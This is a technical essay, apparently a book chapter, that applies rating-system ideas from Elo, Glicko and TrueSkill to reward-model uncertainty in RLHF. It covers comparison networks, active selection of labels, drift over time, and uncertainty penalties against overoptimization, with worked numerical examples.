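We can draw a league as a network, with a point for each player and a line between any two who have met. The results of their games measure the gap between their ratings. If no line joins two groups, like the two chess clubs that never met, no number of games within the groups can place them on one scale.

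A prior still gives an answer, but that answer can look far too certain. Suppose each club has 100 members, and every member starts at 1500 with an independent RD of 350. Games within a club provide evidence about the differences between its members but not about their average, so the gap between the two clubs' averages keeps its starting standard deviation of $350\sqrt{2/100}$, or about 50 points. An exact Bayesian calculation would therefore give a 95% chance that the averages are within 97 points of each other, even if one club teaches beginners and the other trains grandmasters. That confidence comes entirely from assuming that both clubs draw their members from the same population.

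One game between the clubs reduces uncertainty about the rating gap between them more than any number of games within each club. Suppose we know exactly how the members of each club compare with one another, but our estimate of the gap between the clubs has a standard deviation of 350 points. A game between two members who look evenly matched, one from each club, lowers the standard deviation to 247 points for all 10,000 pairings across the clubs.

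Without a prior, one such game isn't enough, because the best fit would put the winner's club infinitely far ahead. The maximum-likelihood ratings are all finite only if, however the players are split into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Sparse tournaments often fail to meet this condition, which helps explain why maximum likelihood predicted so badly in Varin and Firth's simulations.

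Once the network is connected, the uncertainty in the rating gap between two players depends on which pairs have played each other. Suppose A and B play 100 even games, which gives the gap between them a standard error of $347/\sqrt{100}$, or 35 points. B and C also play 100 even games, so their gap has the same standard error. A and C have never met, so we estimate their gap by adding the other two. The variances also add, so the standard error is $35\sqrt2$, or 49 points.

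The uncertainty in the rating gap between two players grows with the length of the chain of games connecting them. With ten links of 100 games each, the gap between the players at the two ends has a standard error of 110 points. Another 100 games spread evenly along the chain would reduce it only to 105. Ten games between the two end players, if they are about equally strong, would reduce it to 78, because the chain and the direct games give independent estimates of the gap, and their precisions add.

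Features in a reward model can create the same kind of bottleneck. In the earlier example, the 100 comparisons were all between long, polite answers and short, neutral ones, and the score of a long, rude answer still had a standard deviation of 1.41. Another 100 comparisons of the same kind would not change it. A single comparison between a long, neutral answer and a short, polite one would lower it to 1.15, because it adds to the precision matrix $H$ in a direction where the others added nothing.

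### Are fair matches the most informative?

TrueSkill chooses games by the match-quality formula from the Halo 2 test. The formula divides the chance of a draw by the highest chance of a draw that any two players could have, in the limit where the draw margin shrinks to zero. Herbrich and colleagues argue that a good match has an unpredictable result, so "the goals of matchmaking and finding the most informative matches are aligned".

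If every player has the same $\sigma$, a game between players with equal means is both the fairest and the most informative. But greater uncertainty lowers match quality and leaves more to learn. The table compares three games on the Xbox scale, each between two players rated 25, assuming no draws.

| Game | Match quality | $\sigma$ before | $\sigma$ after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two veterans | 0.97 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.99 and 0.99 |
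| Newcomer and veteran | 0.57 | 8.33 and 1.00 | 6.35 and 1.00 |
| Two newcomers | 0.45 | 8.33 and 8.33 | 7.20 and 7.20 |

Match quality would be a poor guide to which games to hold if the aim were to learn the most, because we would learn almost nothing from the game with the highest match quality. It works better for choosing an opponent for a particular newcomer. It favours the veteran over another newcomer, and a game against the veteran also gives a more precise estimate of the newcomer's skill.

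Xbox Live had good reason to care about fairness. In more than half of games between two newcomers, the stronger player would have at least a 90% chance of winning, and such games aren't much fun for the weaker player. A developer collecting labels doesn't need to match responses fairly, so they can choose comparisons purely for how much information they provide.

### How much is one label worth?

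Suppose a reward model forecasts a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer the first response in each of two pairs. For the first pair, it assigns all its probability to annotators being evenly split. For the second, it gives equal weight to 10% of annotators preferring the first response and to 90% preferring it. A label on the first pair would leave the forecast unchanged, while a label on the second would make one of the two possible splits much more likely than the other.

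The expected information gain puts a number on this difference. Let $p$ be the chance that an annotator prefers the first response, which is uncertain because the model's weights are. Then

$$I=h(\mathbb{E}[p])-\mathbb{E}[h(p)],\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The first term is the total unpredictability of the label, in bits. The second is the part that would remain if we knew $p$, which is outcome noise. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic part, the only part that a label can reduce. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) traces the measure to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley.

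For the first pair, both terms are 1, so the label provides 0 bits of information. For the second pair, the first term is still 1, but $h(0.1)$ and $h(0.9)$ are both 0.47, so the label provides 0.53 bits. The same calculation for the TrueSkill games gives 0.54 bits when the two newcomers play and 0.025 bits when the two veterans play.

*RewardUQ* notes that some methods use the gap between two scores as a measure of uncertainty. A rule that picks the pair with the smallest gap can't distinguish between our two pairs, and might use the whole comparison budget on evenly matched pairs.

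The formula values one label at a time, but developers usually collect labels in large batches. If two annotators judge the second pair independently, the first label provides 0.53 bits of information and the second label adds only 0.21. A rule that scores each comparison separately would count 0.53 bits for each. Near-copies of the same comparison cause the same problem, because their labels would give the model much the same information.

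Expected information gain also weights all information equally, so it can favor a comparison to determine which of two terrible responses is worse, even if the policy would never produce either.

### How many labels does it save?

Early attempts at active learning, which means choosing which comparisons to collect, were discouraging. Christiano and colleagues showed people the clips on which their ensemble disagreed most, but Cercola and colleagues point out that this made the results worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving found no benefit over random choice when they tried a similar rule on summaries.

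*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to report a large reduction in the number of comparisons needed. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two for comparison. An ensemble of ten small networks estimated the uncertainty. One rule chose the pair whose predicted preference varied most across the ensemble, which is close to choosing the pair with the highest expected information gain. It did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting poor responses.

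The best rule was double Thompson sampling. It picks a random member of the ensemble and takes the response that member scores highest, then keeps picking members at random until one scores a different response highest. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best. This rule matched the performance of 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons with about a tenth as many labels.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested the ensemble's uncertainty by comparing its forecasts with those of a single network. The ensemble predicted single labels about as well as the single network, but it was much better at predicting several labels jointly. The two coins from the first section show why joint forecasts are a useful test. The fair coin and the untested one both have a 50% chance of landing heads once, but the chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the untested one.

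This experiment used a larger reward model in place of human annotators, both to label the comparisons and to evaluate the final results. Its labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but real annotators' choices may follow it less closely.

A follow-up paper, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), again used simulated annotators but trained a 9-billion-parameter policy as the labels came in. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the method selected the pair whose predicted preference varied most across an ensemble of 100 networks. For a prompt asking whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative, the method selected "positive" and "Neutral." The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

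With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched conventional training on 200,000. Part of that gain doesn't depend on uncertainty, because updating the policy as labels arrived did much better than conventional training even with random pairs. Picking the most variable pair worked well here, although a similar rule had done less well in 2024. This is probably because the responses now came from an improving policy, so fewer labels went to bad responses.

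Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million well-chosen labels would match a billion conventional ones. They get this figure by extending the conventional method's curve 5,000 times beyond its last data point, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

Melo and colleagues took the human-labeled Reddit comparisons that Gleave and Irving had used, hid the labels, and used each method to choose which to reveal. Choosing by expected information gain alone was no better than choosing at random, which agrees with Gleave and Irving's result. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct, so the rule was selecting many near-duplicates.

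Adding a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen fixed this. The new method needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which weren't in the training data. The reduction on Reddit posts was about the same with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. Melo and colleagues didn't train a policy, so we don't know how many fewer labels the method would need to produce equally good responses.

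Other experiments are harder to interpret. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) chose prompts as well as responses. They looked for prompts where an optimistic estimate of the best response's value was far above a pessimistic one. They trained policies directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and reported gains of more than 13% over the baselines when labels were limited. However, they describe their results as somewhat noisy, and an AI model supplied the labels. They measured uncertainty with dropout, and the spread of dropout estimates doesn't necessarily shrink as data accumulate.

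Cercola and colleagues used a Bayesian linear head to choose pairs for a very small language model and another reward model to label them. After 1,400 labels, their best setting predicted 59.7% of preferences correctly, compared with 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. The random baseline did worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests that luck played a large part. The best setting in the larger run compared a response that might be the best with another strong one, much as double Thompson sampling does, and gave no weight to seeking out variance.

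### A null result from 2026

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of the policies' own responses, using several AI judges. Policies trained with active selection did not consistently win more comparisons than those trained with random selection, and each cycle of choosing and training took about 20 times as long.

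Their explanation is that a modern language model has already learned most of what it needs, and its own responses are varied enough for a random pair to be useful. This seems plausible and would also explain why selection rules look so much better when compared with conventional training than with random selection from fresh responses.

But Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. It picks the prompts where the policy's responses are least predictable, then the response pairs whose implied scores are furthest apart. A wide gap often means the model is already confident about which response will be preferred. In our example, the rule would pass over the pair worth 0.53 bits because the two responses have equal predicted scores. The experiment is good evidence against this rule and a useful warning about the computation required, but it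 is weaker evidence about rules designed to gain information.

Active selection did help in some fragile runs. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and one of the judges, random selection lowered scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, while active selection left them almost unchanged. The standard deviation for random selection was 15.9 because some runs collapsed. Stronger models showed much smaller differences between the two methods.

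Researchers also disagree about what an information-seeking rule should aim for. Two common targets from classical experimental design are D-optimality, which shrinks the overall volume of uncertainty about the weights, and G-optimality, which reduces the largest uncertainty in any prediction. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that neither suits the structure of preference learning. Their two alternatives needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic data. RewardUQ adds that most studies in this area try only one way of estimating uncertainty, so it's hard to tell whether a disappointing result comes from the selection rule or from the uncertainty estimates it relies on.

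### Can choosing comparisons bias the scores?

Choosing which pairs to compare doesn't cause bias if the choice depends only on the texts and earlier labels, and the model is correct. Bayes' rule then gives the same posterior as if the same pairs had been picked at random.

Ratings can become misleading when whoever chooses the comparisons has information that the model lacks. Herbrich and colleagues noticed that some Xbox players protected their ratings by picking opponents carefully or by not playing at all. A player who can spot overrated opponents will gain points without getting any better, and TrueSkill can't distinguish those gains from real improvement.

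A wrong model causes trouble even if the comparisons are chosen honestly. Suppose 90% of prompts are factual questions, where people prefer the longer answer 73% of the time, and 10% ask for poems, where they prefer the shorter one 73% of the time. The reward model has a single weight for length, so it can't fit both preferences. If prompts are sampled at random for labelling, the longer answer wins 68% of comparisons, and the model learns to favour length, which is right for most prompts. Now suppose comparisons between poems are rated more uncertain, so a selection rule gives them half the labels. The longer answer then wins 50% of the time, and the model learns that length doesn't matter.

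Weighting the labels can undo this. Each label on a factual question should count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each label on a poem 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times, which brings the figure back to 68%. But 1,000 labels with these weights are only as informative about the average as 610 random ones, so the correction cancels some of the saving in labels. It also requires every comparison to have had some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair gives the others no chance, so weighting can't correct for it.

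Differences that the model can't detect are more dangerous, because a selection rule based on the model will miss them too. For the earlier pair of answers that differ only in the dose of a drug, the Bayesian linear head predicts no difference in quality, with no uncertainty, so the expected information gain is exactly zero. An annotator would spot the overdose immediately, but the rule would never select the pair. Random selection would occasionally include such a pair.

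Selection can also lower the quality of the labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises the concern that people may struggle to answer questions chosen purely for their informativeness. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus for unusual prompts could favour nonsensical ones. Pairs on which people disagree can also waste labels if the model's uncertainty estimate treats that disagreement as a lack of data. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) addresses the systematic errors of AI annotators. If a judge favours long answers, the reward model will learn that preference faster from well-chosen pairs.

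A developer could guard against several of these problems by choosing part of each batch, say a fifth, at random. Every kind of comparison then has some chance of selection, which makes reweighting possible. A few of the random pairs, kept out of training, also provide a fair test of the model's accuracy. Accuracy on the actively chosen pairs would be misleading, because the rule picked them for being hard to predict.

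## Should uncertainty grow with time?

The calculations so far have given a ten-year-old result the same weight as yesterday's. That can work badly for people, who improve with practice and get rusty without it. Winn's *Allowing the skills to vary* reports that when Microsoft first tried TrueSkill on real players, some improved a lot, but their ratings seemed to get stuck at low values and they kept getting poor matches. The model treated skill as constant, so every game narrowed $\sigma$ until new results could hardly move the rating.

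### Drift and volatility

Rating systems fix this by widening the belief about a player between games. If a player's last games were $t$ rating periods ago, Glicko raises the RD to

$$\min\!\left(350,\ \sqrt{\mathrm{RD}^2+c^2t}\right).$$

The variance grows linearly with time because Glicko models skill as a random walk, and the variances of independent steps add. Glicko caps the rating deviation at 350, so a long-absent player's rating is never more uncertain than a newcomer's.

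The constant $c$ sets the speed. Suppose it should take 100 months for an RD of 50 to grow back to 350. Then $c=\sqrt{(350^2-50^2)/100}=34.6$, and the RD is 61 after one idle month, 130 after a year and 250 after 50 months. Before the break, a win over an equal opponent of known strength would have added 7 points. After a year away, it adds 43. The rating itself doesn't change during the break, since the random walk is as likely to go up as down. (For someone who has stopped playing, down seems likelier.)

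Drift also stops an active player's RD from shrinking to zero. With the same $c$ and five even games a month, RD levels off at about 69, and each game then moves the rating as much as it would in Elo with a K-factor of 28. Elo's constant K-factor is therefore about right for a regular player whose strength drifts, although it is too large for a veteran whose strength never changes.

TrueSkill adds $\tau^2$ to a player's variance before each game, and $\tau$ is usually 25/300, or 0.083 on the Xbox scale. In two-player games between evenly matched players, $\sigma$ then settles at about 0.8. This version adds uncertainty per game rather than per day, so a veteran with a $\sigma$ of 1 starts the next game at 1.003, whether the last one was a minute or a year ago.

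Glickman (2001) points out in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* that a fixed rate of drift suits gradual change but not sudden change. His model lets the rate vary, an idea from models of financial markets. Glicko-2 therefore gives each player a volatility $\omega$ and adds $\omega^2$ to the player's variance every period.

To update $\omega$, Glicko-2 compares the player's results with what it expected. Let $\Delta$ be the change in rating that the period's games would suggest on their own, and $d$ their standard error. If the model is right, $\Delta^2$ should average $V=\mathrm{RD}^2+d^2+\omega^2$. The new volatility solves

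$$\frac{\omega^2(\Delta^2-V)}{2V^2}=\frac{\ln\omega^2-\ln\omega_{\text{old}}^2}{a^2}.$$

The left side is positive when the results are more surprising than expected, which pushes $\omega$ up. The right side keeps $\omega$ near its old value, and the constant $a$ controls how strongly.

In practice, $\omega$ can react very slowly. For example, a player with an RD of 50, a volatility of 10.4 points and $a=0.5$ might win all ten games in a period against equal opponents of known strength. The gain estimated from the games alone is 347 points, when a typical change would be about 121. Yet $\omega$ rises by only 0.3%, and the RD still falls from 50 to 46. Glickman describes uncertainty as rising after a series of inconsistent results, but with these settings the series would have to be long. This may be why Glicko-2 predicted hardly any better than Glicko in Thorrez's esports tests.

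Volatility also gives players a reason to cheat. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) calls Glicko-2 flawed in practice because of the incentives it can create. A player who loses a run of games on purpose can look volatile and then gain more than usual from each win.

### If everyone improves together

If every chess player improved by 100 points over a decade, game results couldn't show it, because they depend only on the differences between players' ratings.

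A model with drift can still appear to show whether the general standard has changed. If 100 players each drift independently by 60 points a year, their average should move by only about 6 points a year, or 33 points in 30 years. The model will therefore give a high probability that the general standard has hardly changed, but this result comes from the assumption that players drift independently, not from the games.

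In *TrueSkill Through Time* (2008), Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues rated players from 150 years of chess and concluded that the overall standard had risen. They discuss an objection from Rod Edwards, who had built his own historical ratings. If two equal players learn of the same breakthrough at the same time and play only each other, their results can't reveal the improvement. Dangauthier and colleagues reply that knowledge spreads unevenly in practice, so games between players who have it and players who don't may reveal some of the improvement.

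When young players start beating older ones, we can't tell from the results alone whether the young are stronger than earlier generations were or the old have declined. An opponent that never changes, such as a chess program with fixed code, could separate the two explanations if it played in every decade.

### Going back over old games

Glicko and TrueSkill only update ratings forward in time. If Ann beats Bob, and Bob later turns out to be a master, neither system goes back to raise her rating.

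The damage can appear after only three games. Landfried and Mocskos (2025), in a software paper also titled *TrueSkill Through Time*, give an example with no drift in which Ann beats Bob, Bob beats Cat and Cat beats Ann. Each player has one win and one loss, so their ratings should be equal. On a scale where $\beta=1$ and everyone starts at 0, TrueSkill ends with Ann at −2.7, Bob at 0.1 and Cat at 0.2. Taken at face value, those ratings give Bob a 97% chance of beating Ann. Refitting all three games together puts everyone at 0.

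The refit gets the ratings right but understates the uncertainty. Like Glicko, it ignores the correlations between players, and it gives each of the three players a $\sigma$ of 2.4. Since they all start with a $\sigma$ of 6 and have played only each other, no $\sigma$ should fall below $6/\sqrt3\approx3.5$.

TrueSkill Through Time gives each player a separate skill value for every year and allows for drift between neighbouring years. It passes messages forward through the years and then backward, repeating until the estimates settle. Before using a game again, it removes that game's previous message so no result counts twice. Dangauthier and colleagues ran it on 3.5 million games between about 206,000 players in less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer of the time.

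With the backward pass, the uncertainty about Bobby Fischer's strength grows after he left chess in 1972, then shrinks as his 1992 rematch with Boris Spassky approaches. The best-fitting drift was 60 points a year, on a scale where a 480-point lead equals about 200 points in ordinary chess ratings. If we knew his strength exactly in both 1972 and 1992, the standard deviation of our 1982 estimate would be 134 points, compared with 190 if we knew it only in 1972.

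The paper gives little evidence that this improves predictions. It compares the method only with a naive forecast that gives every game a 30.3% chance of a draw, and reports log-likelihoods of −3.95 million for the method and −4.23 million for the forecast. But if 30.3% of the games were draws, and the forecast splits the rest evenly between wins and losses, the forecast's log-likelihood should be about −3.84 million, higher than both reported figures. Errors from the approximate calculation have probably distorted the totals.

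Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* provides a better test. It finds the most probable rating curve for every player, given all the games and the assumption that ratings follow a random walk between games. It adjusts one player's entire curve at a time and cycles through the players until the curves stop changing. Each rating on a curve is tied directly only to the ones just before and after it, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of ratings. After a new game, adjusting both players' curves once takes less than a millisecond.

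Coulom tuned each method on 726,648 games from a Go server, then measured how often it picked the winner in 2.3 million later games.

| Method | Refits old games? | Time on the tuning games | Winners predicted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Elo | No | 0.4 s | 55.12% |
| Glicko | No | 0.7 s | 55.52% |
| TrueSkill | No | 0.4 s | 55.54% |
| Bradley-Terry, no drift | Yes | 89 s | 55.67% |
| Bradley-Terry, older games count less | Yes | 90 s | 55.70% |
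| Whole-History Rating | Yes | 252 s | 55.79% |

Whole-History Rating beats Glicko by 0.27 points, which is small but well beyond chance with this many games. More than half of that gain comes from refitting alone, since a refit that assumes players never change beats Glicko by 0.15 points. Coulom was surprised that this refit did so well, because many beginners on the server had improved a great deal. The likely explanation is that experienced players outnumbered them. Whole-History Rating applies the same rate of drift to every player, though beginners change faster.

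Giving old games less weight did nearly as well, but it makes uncertainty grow much too fast. The best setting cut a game's weight by a factor of $e$ every 400 days. Ignoring the prior, an idle player's RD would then rise from 50 to about 490 in five years. With the drift that suited Whole-History Rating, it would reach 167.

### Players that never change

If drift describes real change, it should make ratings worse where nothing changes. The finals of Halite, a programming contest, can test this because entrants couldn't change their programs once the finals began. The 1,592 programs played 95,562 games, and the organisers rated them with TrueSkill.

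Haskin's *A Quick Rating System Comparison* repeatedly held out a tenth of the games and predicted them from the rest. TrueSkill with its usual drift put 44.45% of pairs in the wrong order. Removing the drift by setting $\tau$ to zero lowered the error to 43.78%, close to the 43.64% from refitting all the games at once. Dropping the assumption that skill changes over time, which was false for these programs, therefore gave most of the benefit of a full refit. The refit initially took about three hours, but a newer algorithm cut this to 13 seconds.

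In another of Haskin's results, however, drift helped. When TrueSkill processed the games in reverse order, adding drift reduced the error from 49.6% to 48.6%. Reversing the order didn't make the programs' strengths any more changeable, so drift probably helped by letting later games correct mistakes that TrueSkill's approximations had made earlier. Drift can therefore compensate for a poor calculation even when strengths are fixed.

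Zhou and Xu used Glicko-2 to rate programs that write stories and dialogue in *Learning to Compare for Better Training and Evaluation* (2020). They switched off the growth in uncertainty for idle players because they were rating frozen copies of the programs. They didn't test whether this improved the ratings, but the reasoning is sound as long as the judge also stays the same, which was possible here because the judge was a trained network.

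Letting uncertainty grow can make sense even for a fixed text. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) rates system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model. At each training step, the model tries the same problems under three different prompts, and TrueSkill treats the ranking of the prompts as the result of a match. The prompts don't change, but the model does, and advice that helps it early in training may be useless later. The paper therefore keeps TrueSkill's drift so the ratings can adapt.

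The drift can't have had much effect, though. Only the ten newest prompts are eligible for selection, and the method creates about 1.2 prompts per step, so a prompt stays eligible for about eight steps. Drift adds at most 0.06 to its variance in that time. By comparison, a prompt made by editing another inherits its parent's rating with 1 added to the variance, which is 18 times as much. The limit to recent prompts probably does more than drift to keep out-of-date ratings from mattering.

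### What ages in a reward model?

Unlike a player, who can improve with practice or get rusty, a response stays the same. If annotators compared two poems a year ago and people's taste in poetry hasn't changed, the result is as informative now as it was then. Widening the error bars every month would needlessly discount that evidence.

It would also miss the change that matters most during training, because a policy can move far from the labelled responses in an afternoon, long before a monthly increase would have much effect. The Bayesian linear head accounts for this movement without tracking time, at least for differences that its features capture. In the earlier example with length and tone, if the policy switches from long, polite answers to long, rude ones, the standard deviation of its typical score immediately rises from 0.20 to 1.41. The number of training steps is only a rough guide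 to how far the policy is from the labelled responses, since a policy can also move toward responses that annotators know well.

Time does matter when the judgments themselves change. Some answers go out of date, such as one that names the current president of South Africa. A company may also tell its annotators to penalise flattery, or users may tire of a style they once liked. The model can then let only the affected weights drift. If $u$ is the difference between two responses' features, the variance of the difference in their scores after $t$ months is

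$$u^\top\!\left(H^{-1}+tW\right)u,$$

where the matrix $W$ contains the variance that each weight gains per month.

Suppose people's views on tone are changing, so the weight on tone gains a variance of 0.02 a month, while the weight on length stays fixed. After a year, the standard deviation of the gap between a long, polite answer and a short, neutral one rises from 0.20 to 0.53. For two polite answers that differ only in length, it stays at 0.71. Glicko's rule would have increased both. If annotators become equally stricter about every response to a prompt, the differences between scores don't change and neither does the best policy. This kind of drift would make chess ratings hard to compare across eras, but it does no harm here.

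Widening the error bars accounts for weaker evidence, but only new comparisons can replace that evidence. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward model about once a week on fresh human feedback. A developer who does this still has to decide what to do with the old labels. Keeping only the latest 5,000 of 20,000 equally informative labels would roughly double the error bars, a large and needless loss of precision if people's standards haven't changed.

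A developer can check whether annotators' standards have changed by asking today's annotators to repeat some old comparisons, with two new labels for each pair. Suppose that, over 1,000 pairs, the new labels agree with each other 73% of the time but with the old label only 68% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but careless labelling in the past could. A consistent pattern in the reversals, such as today's annotators more often choosing the less flattering answer, would be better evidence that standards have changed, and would show which weights should drift.

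## How should training act on an uncertain score?

The Xbox Live leaderboards showed $\mu-3\sigma$ rather than a player's estimated skill $\mu$. Herbrich and colleagues chose this score so that only players who were almost certainly very good could reach the top. Their paper calls $\mu-3\sigma$ the 1% lower quantile, but under a normal distribution the chance of a true skill below it is nearer 0.1%. A newcomer with $\mu=25$ and $\sigma=25/3$ starts at 0, and a first win over another newcomer raises the displayed score to 7.6.

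Even a loss can raise the displayed score. If the newcomer loses to a veteran rated 25 with a $\sigma$ of 1, the newcomer's $\mu$ falls to 19.6, but $\sigma$ falls to 6.3, so the displayed score rises from 0 to 0.6. It rises only because the game provided more evidence about the newcomer's skill.

Xbox Live didn't use this cautious number to pick opponents. The best guess about a newcomer's skill is still 25, so a match against someone whose skill really was 0 would be one-sided. How cautious a score should be therefore depends on its use, and overrated responses do particular harm when the score is used to train a policy.

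### Mean, worst member or penalty?

The simplest way to train on an ensemble is to average its members' scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared this with two cautious rules. One takes the lowest score that any member gives. The other starts from the mean and subtracts the variance among the members, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Here is how the rules treat two invented responses, assuming the members share a common zero:

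| | Five members' scores | Mean | Worst member | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain answer | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Odd answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The odd answer has the higher mean score, but the plain one scores higher under both cautious rules. Taking the lowest member's score needs no tuning and works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. But it ignores the other four scores, so a good answer can score badly because one member underrates it.

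Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Let $p$ be our belief about a response's score. Imagine an adversary who can replace $p$ with a gloomier belief $q$, but who must pay $\kappa$ for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The response is then worth the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

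$$\tilde r=\min_q\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_q[r]+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\bigr\}=-\kappa\ln\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-r/\kappa}\bigr].$$

If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^{-r/\kappa}$ is $e^{-\mu/\kappa+\sigma^2/(2\kappa^2)}$. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-\kappa$ gives

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\kappa}.$$

This is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\kappa)$. When $\kappa$ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the probabilities, and the formula gives the mean. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, so the formula gives the worst member's score.

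Suppose response A has a mean score of 2.0 with a $\sigma$ of 0.2, and response B has a mean of 2.6 with a $\sigma$ of 1.0.

| | Mean | $\sigma$ | Penalised score, $\kappa=0.5$ | Penalised score, $\kappa=2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Response A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| Response B | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.60 | 2.35 |

With the penalty, A ranks above B at $\kappa=0.5$ and below it at $\kappa=2$, with the switch at $\kappa=0.8$. More caution seems sensible at small $\kappa$, because the policy then moves much further toward whatever scores highest. At $\kappa=0.5$, training on the plain means would multiply the odds of B against A by 3.3, while training with the penalty would halve them.

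### What the derivation leaves open

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a penalty. If we trust our beliefs and want the highest expected quality, less the usual KL penalty, the right score is the mean, regardless of the spread. Hahami and colleagues derive a score that rewards uncertainty. They treat $e^{r/\kappa}$ as the likelihood that a response is optimal and average it over the belief, which gives $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\kappa)$. The minus sign in the uncertainty penalty comes from the adversary, so the penalty guards against $p$ itself being wrong.

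The size of the penalty is also a choice, because the coefficient that penalizes the adversary needn't equal the KL coefficient used in training. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity. Their paper contains no experiments, but earlier experiments allow a rough check. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in their main policy training, which would imply a $\lambda$ of 50, and 0.1 when they tracked how the ensemble's variance changed during training. They also found that most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked, so the exact value may matter less than the derivation suggests.

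At small $\kappa$, the normal formula can penalise an answer far too harshly. The odd answer in the first table has a variance of 4, so at $\kappa=0.1$ its penalised score is $2-4/0.2=-18$, although no member scored it below −2. The exact formula gives −1.8. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance, when estimated from five scores, has a typical error of 71%. At $\kappa=0.5$, B's penalty of 1.0 would therefore typically be off by about 0.7, twice A's lead.

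Penalising the variance does have one advantage over Xbox Live's rule. Suppose the scores of all responses to a prompt share an extra error, independent of their other errors, with a standard deviation of 3. This error doesn't affect how the responses compare. It adds 9 to each variance, so the variance penalty lowers A and B equally and keeps their order. Under $\mu-3\sigma$, A wins by 1.4 to −0.4 without the shared error, but the order reverses with it, as A scores −7.0 and B scores −6.9.

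### Giving uncertain scores less weight

Another approach treats an uncertain score as weak evidence without assuming the worst. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a score that equals true quality plus independent normal noise. If true quality has mean $m$ and variance $V$ among the responses, the expected quality of a response that scores $r$ is

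$$m+\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2}\,(r-m).$$

With $m=0$ and $V=1$, a score with $\sigma=0.1$ keeps 99% of its value and a score with $\sigma=1$ keeps half. A Glicko rating doesn't need this correction because the prior has already pulled it toward the average. Neither does a score from a Bayesian linear head with a suitable prior, so adding a variance penalty there is extra caution.

The formula also implies that, if every score has the same $\sigma$, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Pushing the score up would then bring diminishing returns but never lower expected quality. Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually fell, so the formula with a constant $\sigma$ cannot fully explain their result.

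Differences in the size of scoring errors alone can make average true quality fall as the score rises. Suppose 99% of responses are familiar, with a score error whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.1, and 1% are unusual, with a $\sigma$ of 1. True quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Responses that score 4 are mostly familiar and have an average quality of 3.4, while those that score 5 are mostly unusual and have an average quality of only 3.1. Discounting each score according to its own $\sigma$ removes the problem by lowering a familiar 4 to 3.96 and an unusual 5 to 2.5.

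Glicko uses a similar discount when an established player meets an opponent whose rating is uncertain, so the game changes the established player's rating less. The policy is in much the same position as that player, since it learns from scores of varying reliability. Pan and colleagues apply this idea to training methods that compare each response's score with the average for its group. These methods usually divide the difference by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the policy toward or away from the response.

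In one example, four responses answer a request for a "brief and practical tip". A short, useful answer scores 8.0. A long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20.0 and raises the group average to 9.0. The useful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66, so training would make the padded answer more likely.

Pan and colleagues multiply each advantage by $V/(V+\sigma_i^2)$, the same fraction as in Gao and colleagues' formula. They estimate $V$ by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores, and they compute advantages by dividing by $\sqrt V$ instead of the group's standard deviation. Suppose the padded answer's score has a noise variance of 100 and the other three scores have almost no noise. The group's variance is about 44, so $V=44-100/4=19$, and the padded answer's advantage drops from 1.66 to 0.40.

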